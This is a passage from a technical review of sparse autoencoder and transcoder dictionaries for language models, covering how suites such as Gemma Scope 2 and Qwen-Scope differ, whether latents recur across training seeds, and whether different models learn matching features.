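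Most newer models have a dictionary for only one layer. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) lists 14 recent additions to Neuronpedia. Three come from Qwen-Scope, and the other 11 each read the residual stream at a single layer near the middle of a model from the Gemma 4, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 or Olmo 3 families. (Olmo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory.) In January 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire published one dictionary for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and one for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. Andy Arditi, an independent contributor to Neuronpedia's collection, trained SAEs for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b.

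The OpenMOSS team has released Llama Scope R1 for a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model, R1. The volunteer project *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* is training a dictionary of 49,152 latents for each layer of a small Gemma 4 chat model and publishing each dictionary when its training finishes.

### When a latent counts as active

The activation rule, σ in the earlier formula, decides which of the encoder's raw scores z = W_enc x + b_enc to keep. Both Gemma suites use JumpReLU:

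JumpReLU_θ(z) = z ⊙ H(z − θ)

H is 1 where its input is positive and 0 elsewhere. Each latent has its own threshold θ, which it learns in training. A score above the threshold passes through unchanged, and a score below it becomes zero. Qwen-Scope uses TopK:

TopK(z)ᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ is among the K largest scores, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a dictionary has four latents, every threshold is 0.5, and K is 2. One token gives the scores (5, 3, 2, 0.2) and another gives (0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). JumpReLU keeps three latents on the first token and one on the second, while TopK keeps two on each, so the average L0 is 2 under both rules. But only JumpReLU keeps the third latent on the first token, and only TopK keeps the second latent on the second token.

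The two teams in the refusal example ranked latents by how often they were active. On a long prompt that touches many subjects, a refusal latent might come 51st in activation strength and drop out of a TopK dictionary with K = 50, but it would stay active in a dictionary that uses a threshold. One team would then report a weaker refusal feature than the other because the dictionaries use different rules to decide which latents are active.

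The suites also differ in what their training rewards. Gemma Scope used the loss given earlier, with a fixed price for each active latent, and its makers tried different prices to get different values of L0. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues chose a target L0★ and penalised distance from it:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(2/L0★)(‖f(x)‖₀ − L0★)²

They added a second penalty for latents that are active very often, and found that a strong version eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. If someone reported latents active on a fifth of all tokens in Qwen3 but none in Gemma 3, this penalty alone could explain the difference.

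*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team's release post, also mentions a version of the Matryoshka loss. It trains the first part of a dictionary to reconstruct activations on its own, which encourages broad features to form there. This is meant to reduce feature absorption, where, for example, a latent for words beginning with S may not activate on "snake" because a separate snake latent covers that word. Qwen-Scope's description of its training mentions no such measure, so its broad latents may have more of these gaps than those in Gemma Scope 2.

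### The same L0 in dictionaries of different sizes

Dictionaries with the same L0 differ in sparsity if they differ in size. A dictionary labeled "16k" has 16,384 latents, so at an L0 of 100, 0.6% of them are active on a typical token. A 64k dictionary has 65,536 latents, so at the same L0 only 0.15% are active. The average latent is therefore active on one token in 164 in the first dictionary and one in 655 in the second. This fourfold gap would appear even if both dictionaries came from the same model.

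A researcher would need a version of the 16k dictionary with an L0 of 25 to bring its share of active latents down to 0.15%. That version would rebuild each activation from a quarter as many directions, probably less accurately. Two dictionaries can match in both L0 and share of active latents only if they have the same width.

Labels can hide this mismatch, because dictionaries with the same label can have different L0s. For the first Gemma Scope, researchers often load the "canonical" dictionary for a layer, the one with an L0 closest to 100, whatever its width. Gemma Scope 2 labels its dictionaries by L0 range. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* calls 10 to 20 "small", 30 to 60 "medium" and 90 to 150 "big". The documentation on Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* download page gives the top range as 60 to 150, so the L0s of two dictionaries from that range could differ by a factor of 2.5. Each dictionary's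 configuration file gives its exact L0. The technical paper calls a width of 262,144 "256k", while the announcement calls it "262k".

### Training text and very long vectors

A dictionary learns latents for what appears in its training text. *Qwen-Scope* reports that adding the direction of latent 36398 to a Qwen3 model's residual stream makes the model continue a modern Chinese story in a classical style. Gemma 3 may also represent classical Chinese as a style of its own even if researchers find no similar latent in Gemma Scope 2, because the text used to train the Gemma dictionaries may have contained too little classical Chinese.

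Google and Alibaba each trained their dictionaries on text similar to their models' training data. This is reasonable for studying one model, since the text draws on what that model knows. In a comparison between models, though, both the model and the dictionary's training text differ. Neither company has made its text mix public, so outsiders can't train a dictionary for another model on the same text. They could do so with SlimPajama, the text collection used to train Llama Scope.

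The suites also differ in how they handle extreme activations. In many models, a few tokens have activation vectors far longer than the rest, most often the first token in a sequence. Lieberum and colleagues excluded the markers for the start and end of a text when training Gemma Scope, which kept the usual outlier out of the training data. Qwen's tokenizer adds no start marker, and the extreme vector falls on the first ordinary token. The Qwen team removed activations with extremely large norms and reports that these outliers were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Researchers using those dictionaries should probably ignore their output for the first token of a prompt.

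Outliers can also distort the standard measure of reconstruction, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). This is the dictionary's squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation. Suppose 999 ordinary tokens each lie at a squared distance of 100 from the average, and the dictionary reconstructs each with a squared error of 20. The FVU is 20%. Adding one outlier at a squared distance of about 1 million, reconstructed with a squared error of 10,000, raises the total error from 19,980 to 29,980 and the total variation from about 100,000 to about 1.1 million. The FVU falls to 2.7%, even though the dictionary reconstructs the ordinary tokens no better than before. Comparing FVUs from two suites therefore requires recomputing both with the same rule for leaving out tokens.

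### Transcoders

An SAE rebuilds the vector it reads. A transcoder reads the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. With x as the input and f(x) as the latents, its prediction and loss are:

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖²

Like an SAE, a transcoder needs an activation rule or a penalty to keep most latents at zero. Gemma Scope 2 also includes skip transcoders, which add a term W_skip x to the prediction. This term handles the linear part of the MLP's computation, so the latents can specialise in the rest. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) contrasts per-layer transcoders with cross-layer transcoders, which are trained jointly and also predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs. Gemma Scope 2 has cross-layer transcoders only for its two smallest models.

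Because a transcoder imitates a computation, researchers mainly use it to trace circuits. If they hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on a later one is linear and easy to calculate. Qwen-Scope has no transcoders, so researchers who want to do this on Qwen3 have to get them elsewhere. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses a set that Hanna and colleagues made in 2025. A comparison of circuits in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 therefore relies on dictionaries from two unrelated groups, even though both models have an official suite.

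*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used transcoders from Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope and the Qwen3 set side by side. Its subtitle gives the main finding, "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise". If many latents just copy individual neurons, researchers could study those neurons without a dictionary. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, go further and argue, against the usual view, that the neurons inside MLPs are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. If they are right, part of the second premise becomes unnecessary, because neurons come with the model and nobody has to choose a width or an L0 for them. But these neurons don't cover the residual stream, the only site where all four suites have SAEs.

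### Choosing dictionaries for a comparison

The fairest comparisons are between models in the same suite. A researcher can take a 64k dictionary with a medium L0 from halfway through Gemma 3 4B and another from halfway through Gemma 3 27B, both trained with the same recipe on the same text. The dictionaries still differ in their number of latents per dimension, about 26 for the 4B model and 12 for the 27B model, because the larger model has longer activation vectors.

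Gemma Scope 2 also suits comparisons between a base model and its chat version. McDougall and colleagues started each chat dictionary from the base dictionary and trained it further on conversations that included Gemma's own replies. Latent 500 in the chat dictionary therefore began as latent 500 in the base dictionary. This makes changes easy to follow, but some of the similarity between the dictionaries comes from their shared starting point. A latent that looks the same in both may have stayed that way because the extra training put little pressure on it to change.

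Comparing models from two developers is harder. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B are probably the best pair among the full suites. Both have residual-stream dictionaries for the base model with 65,536 latents, and both offer an L0 of about 50, so roughly 0.08% of latents are active. Their activation vectors have 3,840 and 4,096 entries, respectively. Gemma's layer 24 is the twenty-fifth of 48 because Google numbers layers from zero. The Qwen table numbers layers from one, so the nearest match in depth is layer 19 of 36. The dictionaries still differ in their activation rule, penalties, training text and treatment of the first token.

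If such a pair shows an interesting difference, the researcher can test it by training one TopK dictionary for the same Gemma layer, with the same width and L0. This would show whether the difference persists when the activation rule changes, and it takes far less compute than training a suite. The Qwen training text is unavailable, so to rule out training text as the explanation, the researcher would have to train new dictionaries for both models on the same text.

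Other combinations are worse matches. Gemma Scope 2 has no dictionaries at Llama Scope's two widths, 32k and 128k. The older Gemma Scope matches Llama Scope better because it has 128k dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 2 9B. A 32k Llama Scope dictionary and a 64k Qwen3-8B dictionary can both have 0.15% of their latents active, but that means 50 latents per token in the Llama dictionary and 100 in the Qwen one.

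Normalisation complicates comparisons at other sites. Google's dictionaries for MLP outputs take as input the vector after a normalisation step that Llama doesn't have, so "MLP output" refers to different quantities in the two families. Google's attention dictionaries use the heads' outputs before the matrix that combines them. Qwen-Scope can't be compared at these sites because it covers only the residual stream.

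A less obvious problem affects comparisons between the chat models Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 3 27B, because their dictionaries were trained on different kinds of text. The Gemma dictionary had further training on conversations, while the Qwen team trained all its dictionaries on pretraining text. Refusals are common in chat conversations and presumably rare in pretraining text, so a missing refusal latent in the Qwen dictionary would be weak evidence that the model doesn't represent refusal.

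The second premise most nearly holds for some newer single dictionaries. David Chanin, who develops the dictionary library SAELens, trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65k latents each on the residual stream near the middle of Gemma 4 E4B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3.5 4B. The models come from three developers, but the trainer, site, width and type of loss are the same. Researchers would still have to compare L0 and the training text. They would also have only one layer per model, which is a problem for studying refusal because the depth at which it can be read varies.

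### Shared numbers and labels

Even when a suite doesn't make two models comparable, it lets researchers examine the same latent in one model. Before suites existed, each team trained its own dictionary, so a latent's number was meaningless to other teams. Now a researcher can identify a Gemma 3 latent by its model, dictionary type, layer, width, L0 label and index, and others can examine exactly that latent. For example, Neuronpedia has a page for latent 26 of the 16k skip transcoder with small L0 at layer 2 of the chat version of Gemma 3 4B.

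SAELens is the usual way to load a dictionary in code. With the details of hardware left out, it takes two commands:

```
sae = SAE.from_pretrained(release, sae_id)
latents = sae.encode(activations)
```

The activations can come from TransformerLens, NNsight or plain Hugging Face code. According to SAELens' documentation, its SAEs work on any array of numbers with the right dimension, and its example passes in random numbers. `encode` therefore returns plausible latents, with no error, even if the activations come from the wrong layer or from a model whose weights TransformerLens has centred.

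Download pages can also be misleading. Google's example for Gemma 3 4B specifies layer 12 from a folder of selected layers, but the technical paper lists the selected layers for that model as 9, 17, 22 and 29. Layer 12 is on the list for the 270M model.

Neuronpedia has a page for each latent that shows the texts on which it is most active, the output tokens it promotes and the share of tokens on which it is active. Visitors can often test a latent on their own text or use it to steer the model. The site has more than 64 million SAE and transcoder latents from Gemma Scope 2, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). The same organisation runs Neuronpedia and SAELens, and the site now uses NNsight to run several of its models.

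Neuronpedia's coverage is uneven. In June 2026 its list included three of Qwen-Scope's 544 dictionaries, each for one layer of a different model. Its *Qwen Scope* page lets visitors browse the latents but not try them on new text.

Labels also need care, because a language model writes most of them after reading examples of text that activate the latent, so each label depends on which texts the model saw. For the transcoder at layer 2, these texts were 238,145 excerpts from chat datasets, each 512 tokens long. A saved copy of the page for latent 26 had no label, only a button to generate one. Two latents in different models may both be labelled "refusal" because of the labelling model's habits, and two latents that do the same thing may have different labels because their examples came from different text.

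Shared latents also make studies less independent. If five teams use the same dictionary and find the same refusal latent in Gemma 3, they have confirmed each other's analysis of that dictionary, and its blind spots affect all five studies. Training the dictionary with a different random seed could have produced different latents. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for one combination of width and L0 at its selected layers, so for some of its dictionaries, teams can check whether a latent depends on the seed.

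### No agreed measure of quality

McDougall and colleagues write that there is "no consensus on what constitutes a reliable metric" for the quality of an SAE or its latents. Lieberum and colleagues had written the same in 2024. With a reliable metric, researchers could pick a Gemma dictionary and a Qwen dictionary of equal quality and worry less about differences in how each was made.

Two dictionaries can have about the same FVU but clearly different delta loss, which is how much worse the model predicts text when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the original activation. Both Google teams report both measures. In both suites, dictionaries for the residual stream have a higher delta loss than those for attention and MLP outputs with about the same FVU. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because everything later in the model depends on the residual stream, so even a small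 error there makes the model's predictions much worse.

Google is unlikely to settle the matter soon. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", though it hopes the suite will be useful to others. In the technical paper, the team is less excited about new SAE designs than about tracing circuits and using existing dictionaries on practical problems, such as debugging strange behaviour. Researchers who compare models from different developers will still have to match settings by hand. Even then, two dictionaries with the same width and L0 may differ in quality, because one model's activations can be harder to reconstruct than another's.

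## Whether features recur when the same model is analysed again

The third premise was that retraining a dictionary on the same model gives the same latents. To test this, researchers train two dictionaries on the same activations with the same settings, changing only the random seed, and count the latents that appear in both. The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they first have to match the latents between the two dictionaries.

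### Pairing latents from two dictionaries

Each latent has a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction, and an encoder direction, which determines the activations it responds to. Researchers usually measure how alike two latents are by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. One could pair each latent in dictionary A with its nearest neighbour in dictionary B, but then several latents in A may get the same partner. The stricter method is a one-to-one assignment π that makes the total similarity as large as possible:

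Σᵢ cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))

Suppose a₁ has cosines of 0.9 with b₁ and 0.8 with b₂, while a₂ has cosines of 0.7 with b₁ and 0.1 with b₂. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both latents in A with b₁. One-to-one assignment pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, because 0.8 + 0.7 is more than 0.9 + 0.1. On real dictionaries the two methods give nearly the same pairs.

Paulo and Belrose assign partners to the latents twice, once using decoder directions and once using encoder directions. They count a latent as shared if it gets the same partner both times and both cosines are at least 0.7. This is far above chance. In the 768 dimensions of a small model, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.15. But two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are still far from identical, since about half of one's squared length is perpendicular to the other. The cut-off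 suits their data because most pairs were either clearly similar or clearly unrelated.

### How many latents recur

The 30% figure from the refusal example came from a dictionary of 131,000 latents for an MLP in Llama 3 8B. Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents for an MLP in the much smaller Pythia-160M and found that two seeds shared 42% of their latents. They then trained seven more dictionaries and found that about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

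Many of these unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well it predicts where the latent is active. Its assigned partner in the second dictionary responds to fragments of longer, often non-English words. A researcher with only that dictionary would have had no sign that the first latent existed.

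The share fell when Paulo and Belrose used more latents or a larger K, and rose with longer training. Earlier studies of GPT-2 reported that over 90% of latents were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries and the older ReLU rule, which sets negative scores to zero and penalises the sum of the rest.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured recurrence for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they computed the share of the other 95 that contained a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The average was about 0.75. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. They also repeated the measurement with other activation rules:

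| Activation rule | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

If the pattern in GPT-2 holds for larger models, a latent from Gemma Scope 2, which uses JumpReLU, is more likely to reappear after retraining than one from Qwen-Scope, which uses TopK, regardless of how the two models differ. More training reduces the share of unstable latents only up to a point; in the TopK setting, it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

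These figures probably overstate how often independent teams would find the same features. Each team gave all its dictionaries the same text in the same order, whereas independent teams would usually also differ in the text or its order.

Published scores also depend on the measure used. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that argues for making consistency a standard, report 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on Pythia-160M. This is the average cosine over all assigned pairs, not the share of latents that recur. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80 but only half would pass the 0.7 threshold. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest consistency for each type of dictionary. TopK scored higher than ReLU in their results, the reverse of the table. One likely reason is that many latents in their ReLU dictionaries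 were hardly ever active, which lowered the average.

### Latents, subspaces and effects

When a latent fails to reappear, the new dictionary may still capture the same information with different latents. Suppose some activations vary within a plane. One dictionary covers the plane with three latents pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another uses 60°, 180° and 300°. Either dictionary can rebuild any point in the plane exactly from two active latents, so both capture the same information. But each latent is 60° from the nearest latent in the other dictionary, a cosine of 0.5, so by the usual test none of the three recurs.

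Gerasimov and colleagues think this explains much of the instability. They built artificial data from 100 known features, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every dictionary, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable latents also accounted well for another's.

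This is a weaker kind of recurrence than it may sound. By the paper's measure of effective dimension, the unstable latents take up roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and any two 450-dimensional subspaces must share at least 132 dimensions. The paper does not claim that every unstable latent arises this way. Better evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents in one dictionary from their directions alone. It did almost as well on dictionaries it had not seen.

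The unstable latents also have less effect on the model. Because they are active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable latent. Removing the stable ones still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

A dictionary's overall effect recurs more easily than its individual latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four types of dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, using activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each with a version trained on 500 million. At 25 million tokens, the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions about as well as those of the full version. The latents needed more data to converge. On Gemma-2-2B, the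 share of latents that matched the full version rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 28.9% at 50 million for BatchTopK (a variant of TopK that applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens), and from 28.4% to 47.3% for ReLU.

The figures are much higher without the 0.7 threshold, when the encoder and decoder assignments only have to give the same partner. For BatchTopK at 5 million tokens, the figure is 66.6%. But latents matched this way can be unrelated. In one pair, a latent for medical topics was matched with one for mathematical expressions and code.

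The study varied the amount of data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the random seed. In two of its three example pairs, both latents have the same index number, which would be very unlikely if the dictionaries had been initialised with different random numbers. If they were initialised with the same ones, the shares of features that recur would probably be lower for fully independent runs.

Good overall reconstruction doesn't tell a researcher whether one particular latent has the same effect as its counterpart. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two models that process images, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent's contribution from one layer and recorded the change δ in the model's output, then did the same with its partner from another seed to get δ′. The pair passes if

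Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

where the sums run over a set of test images. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. When Li shuffled the pairs, none did.

At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 latent pairs with encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7 still failed the test. Two latents can point the same way but be active on different parts of an image. Li also usually could not replace a poorly matched latent with a weighted combination of latents from the other dictionary. This is evidence against the idea that a feature that doesn't recur as a single latent is instead spread across several, though nobody has shown that language models behave the same way.

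### Whether there is a right set of latents to find

Some researchers expected a large enough dictionary to contain the model's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Seed dependence is evidence against uniqueness. Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity.

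To test whether smaller dictionaries were complete, researchers moved latents from larger dictionaries into them. In a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding latents of this kind generally improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, so it had missed some information altogether.

To test whether latents can be split into smaller units, researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-latent dictionary. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 units and explained 55% of the variance. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others.

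Larger dictionaries combine features because the sparsity penalty favours descriptions with fewer active latents. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, but each description needs two active latents, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so only one needs to be active at a time. Training therefore favours the combined latents even if the model itself represents colour and shape separately.

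Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that true units exist. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the model and the text, larger dictionaries recover more of the underlying features, starting with the most common. The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will persist in every larger one. In two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, about 70% of the latents in 4,000-latent dictionaries had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,000. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents.

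These results make a common core of features more plausible, but they don't show that any given latent belongs to it. Peng and colleagues also varied dictionary size and training text but not the random seed.

### Common latents and better training

Defenders of dictionaries can reply that the latents people care about are mostly stable. Song and colleagues found that latents active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, while the most active group averaged 0.96. Paulo and Belrose saw the same tendency, but a fair number of unmatched latents were active more often than latents found in all nine dictionaries.

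Somebody studying refusal, deception or knowledge of dangerous chemistry may be relying on some of the least repeatable latents, because these subjects are probably rare in the web text used to train most dictionaries.

Another approach is to change the training. An ordinary encoder computes all the latents' values in one step and often misses the best values for its dictionary. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a search for the best sparse combination for each activation. Averaged over two small language models and two vision models, the decoder cosine between seeds was 0.84, about 18% higher than the average of six standard methods. The correlation between matched latents' values was 0.78, which was 36% higher. The search increases the compute needed for training, and nobody has yet tried it on models with billions of parameters.

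Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many seeds and started a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one.

Runs can also agree because they start from the same initial values. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that the first Gemma Scope used one seed for all its dictionaries, so similarities between its layers may be partly due to the shared seed. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) similarly attributes the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs, which build each direction from a fixed set of reference points, to how they are initialised and how their developers measured stability.

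### What a fixed public dictionary secures

A second team can use a published dictionary to check the same latent that the first team reported, without retraining anything.

This is enough for some claims. Qwen-Scope's latent 36398 steers a Qwen3 model towards classical Chinese. The dictionary was used only to find the vector, so the model's response to it stays the same even if a dictionary trained with another seed doesn't contain that vector.

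Finding a latent for classical style in one dictionary doesn't establish that the model uses that direction as one of its own units, or that it has exactly one unit for classical style. Another seed might divide the same information differently and give equally good reconstructions. A single dictionary is even weaker evidence that a feature is absent. If a refusal latent appears in half of all training runs, a team with one public dictionary has an even chance of missing it, and searching that dictionary again won't help. With five independently trained dictionaries, the chance of missing it in all of them is about 3%.

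Retraining dictionaries can provide evidence that a public dictionary alone can't. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable. Recurrence therefore distinguished trained networks from random ones, which description scores often failed to do in Heap and colleagues' experiments.

A latent that recurs in every run may still come partly from the method. Runs with different seeds share the same sparsity penalty, so they may all learn a single "blue square" latent even if the model treats colour and shape separately. Checking for this requires a different width or activation rule, or an intervention that tests whether the model treats the two separately.

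Song and colleagues want researchers to report a consistency score routinely, preferably broken down by how often latents are active. They don't demand perfect agreement, and they accept that a single dictionary is fine for exploration. Their request is reasonable for any paper that draws a conclusion from one named latent. It requires at least one more training run, which is a small addition compared with training a whole suite.

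### The same-model baseline

To interpret the match rate between two models' dictionaries, a reader needs to know how often latents recur when someone retrains a dictionary on the same model. Suppose a study finds that 25% of the latents in one model's dictionary have a match in another model's. If only 30% recur when the first dictionary is retrained on its own model, the two models look almost as alike as the method can show. If 80% recur, the 25% match rate suggests a large difference between the models, or between the ways the two dictionaries were made.

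The same-model baseline has to use the same width, L0, activation rule, training text and matching test as the cross-model comparison, since each of these affects how often features recur. Both models need a baseline, because one model's latents may be less repeatable than the other's. The runs for each baseline also need different seeds, because a shared initialisation would inflate the recurrence rate. Gemma Scope 2's extra seeds provide this baseline for a few of its dictionaries, but a comparison with Qwen3 would require someone to train a second Qwen3 dictionary.

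## Whether different models learn matching features

The fourth premise was that some rule determines which latent in one model corresponds to which in another. Such a rule is useful only if matching latents exist, as the universality hypothesis predicts. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) credits the hypothesis to Chris Olah and colleagues, who reported in 2020 that different vision models have similar early layers.

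The hypothesis has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, things that one model represents close together are also close together in the other, even though the coordinates differ. In the strong form, each latent in one model has a counterpart in the other that is active on the same text. Comparing two models' refusal latents relies on the strong form, but much of the evidence concerns only the weak one.

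### Same distances, different latents

Suppose two models each use a plane to represent whether a text is French and whether it is about law. Model A's dictionary has one latent for each property, a₁ and a₂. Model B's two latents are turned by 45 degrees relative to A's:

b₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2

b₂ = (a₂ − a₁)/√2 + √2

The constant at the end only keeps the values from going below zero. For four texts, the latents have these values:

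| Text | a₁ (French) | a₂ (law) | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| French recipe | 2 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| English contract | 0 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| French contract | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

B has the same geometry as A, so any two texts are exactly as far apart in both models. The two recipes are 2 apart, and the English recipe and the French contract are 2.8 apart. But B has no French latent. Its b₁ rises with the number of the two properties a text has, and b₂ is highest for English contracts. Across the four texts, b₁ has a correlation of 0.71 with both a₁ and a₂, so there is no reason to pair it with one rather than the other.

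Dictionary training might prevent this because it penalises active latents, and A needs only one per text on average while B needs 1.5. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) treats sparsity as an extra assumption. Claims of convergence usually require only that models' representations match up to some transformation, but dictionary learning also assumes that what they share is sparse. If that assumption holds, training should find A's latents in both models, though researchers have to check whether it does.

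### Four measures of similar geometry

Studies of the weak form mostly use four measures. Each takes the same list of items, such as texts, as represented in two models.

- **Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** computes the distance between every two items in each model, then the rank correlation between the two lists of distances.
- **Centered kernel alignment (CKA)** puts the items' vectors into two matrices X and Y, with one row per item and the average subtracted, and computes ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖). The result is 1 if the two sets differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale.
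- **Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA)** keeps the main directions of variation in each model, looks for pairs of directions whose values correlate as strongly as possible, and averages those correlations. It is more lenient than RSA because it ignores stretching along a direction.
- **Mutual nearest neighbours** finds each item's k closest items in both models and reports the share that appear on both lists.

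All four ignore rotations, so they would give models A and B a perfect score.

### Latents in related models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper they revised in 2025, tested whether the latents of two dictionaries have a similar arrangement. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the same text through both models, about 30,000 tokens for Pythia and 22,500 for Gemma. For each latent in one dictionary, find the latent in the other whose activation correlates with it most strongly across tokens.
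2. Filter the pairs. They drop latents that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with a correlation below 0.1, and pairs with no keyword in common among the five tokens that activate each latent most. They also remove cases where several latents have the same partner.
3. Put the decoder directions of the remaining latents into two matrices, with partners in the same row, and compute SVCCA and RSA.
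4. Shuffle the pairs, usually 100 times, and compute the scores again. The similarity counts as statistically meaningful if fewer than 5% of the shuffles do as well as the real pairing.

| Models | Layers | Pairs left after filtering | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B and its chat version | 12 and 12 | about 50% | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 11 and 21 | 10–30% | 0.70 |
| Llama 3 8B (chat) and Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 25 and 25 | 7% | 0.30 |

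Random pairings of the Gemma latents scored below 0.01. Scores were highest between middle layers, and a model's first layer never matched anything significantly. Groups of latents on one subject often scored well too. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, 24 latents for emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Latents for countries passed the same test in Pythia but failed it between Gemma 1 and Gemma 2.

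These results support the weak form for a minority of latents. The RSA score for the two Gemma 2 models was far above the 0.0004 for random pairs, but it was still only 0.195, so the distances between latents in one model only weakly predict the distances in the other. Scoring above random pairs shows that the pairing contains some information, but not that the paired latents are the same feature. Latents can also match well individually without sharing an arrangement. Lan and colleagues mention sets of pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 and an SVCCA score of about 0.03.

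The share of latents that can be matched also depends heavily on the dictionaries. With public dictionaries trained on about 8 billion tokens, 20% to 30% of pairs passed the filters. With dictionaries that Lan and colleagues trained themselves on 100 million tokens, only 2% to 4% did. A reader who saw only the lower figure might conclude that the models share almost no features.

### A transformer and Mamba

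Every pair in that study came from a single model family. Wang and colleagues made a bolder comparison, between the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which passes a running state from token to token instead of using attention. They trained a dictionary of 24,576 latents on the residual stream after every layer, 12 in Pythia and 24 in Mamba, and recorded the latents' activations on a million tokens. Each Pythia latent i then gets the score

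ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(vᵢ, vⱼ)

where vᵢ is the list of its activations and j runs over all of Mamba's latents, about 590,000 of them. The best of so many candidates will look fairly good by luck, so the team also matched Pythia against random dictionaries with the same number of latents and the same sparsity. The average score there was almost always below 0.2.

The team also ran a same-model baseline and a baseline with another training run of Pythia. They later repeated all of this on models with 2.8 billion parameters.

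| What each Pythia latent is matched against | Average score, small models | Average score, 2.8B models |
|---|---|---|
| A retrained dictionary for the same model | 0.806 | 0.878 |
| Another training run of Pythia | 0.725 | 0.847 |
| Mamba | 0.681 | 0.792 |

In the small models, more than 55% of Pythia's latents had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.7, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95. Single neurons matched much less closely, with fewer than 15% above 0.4.

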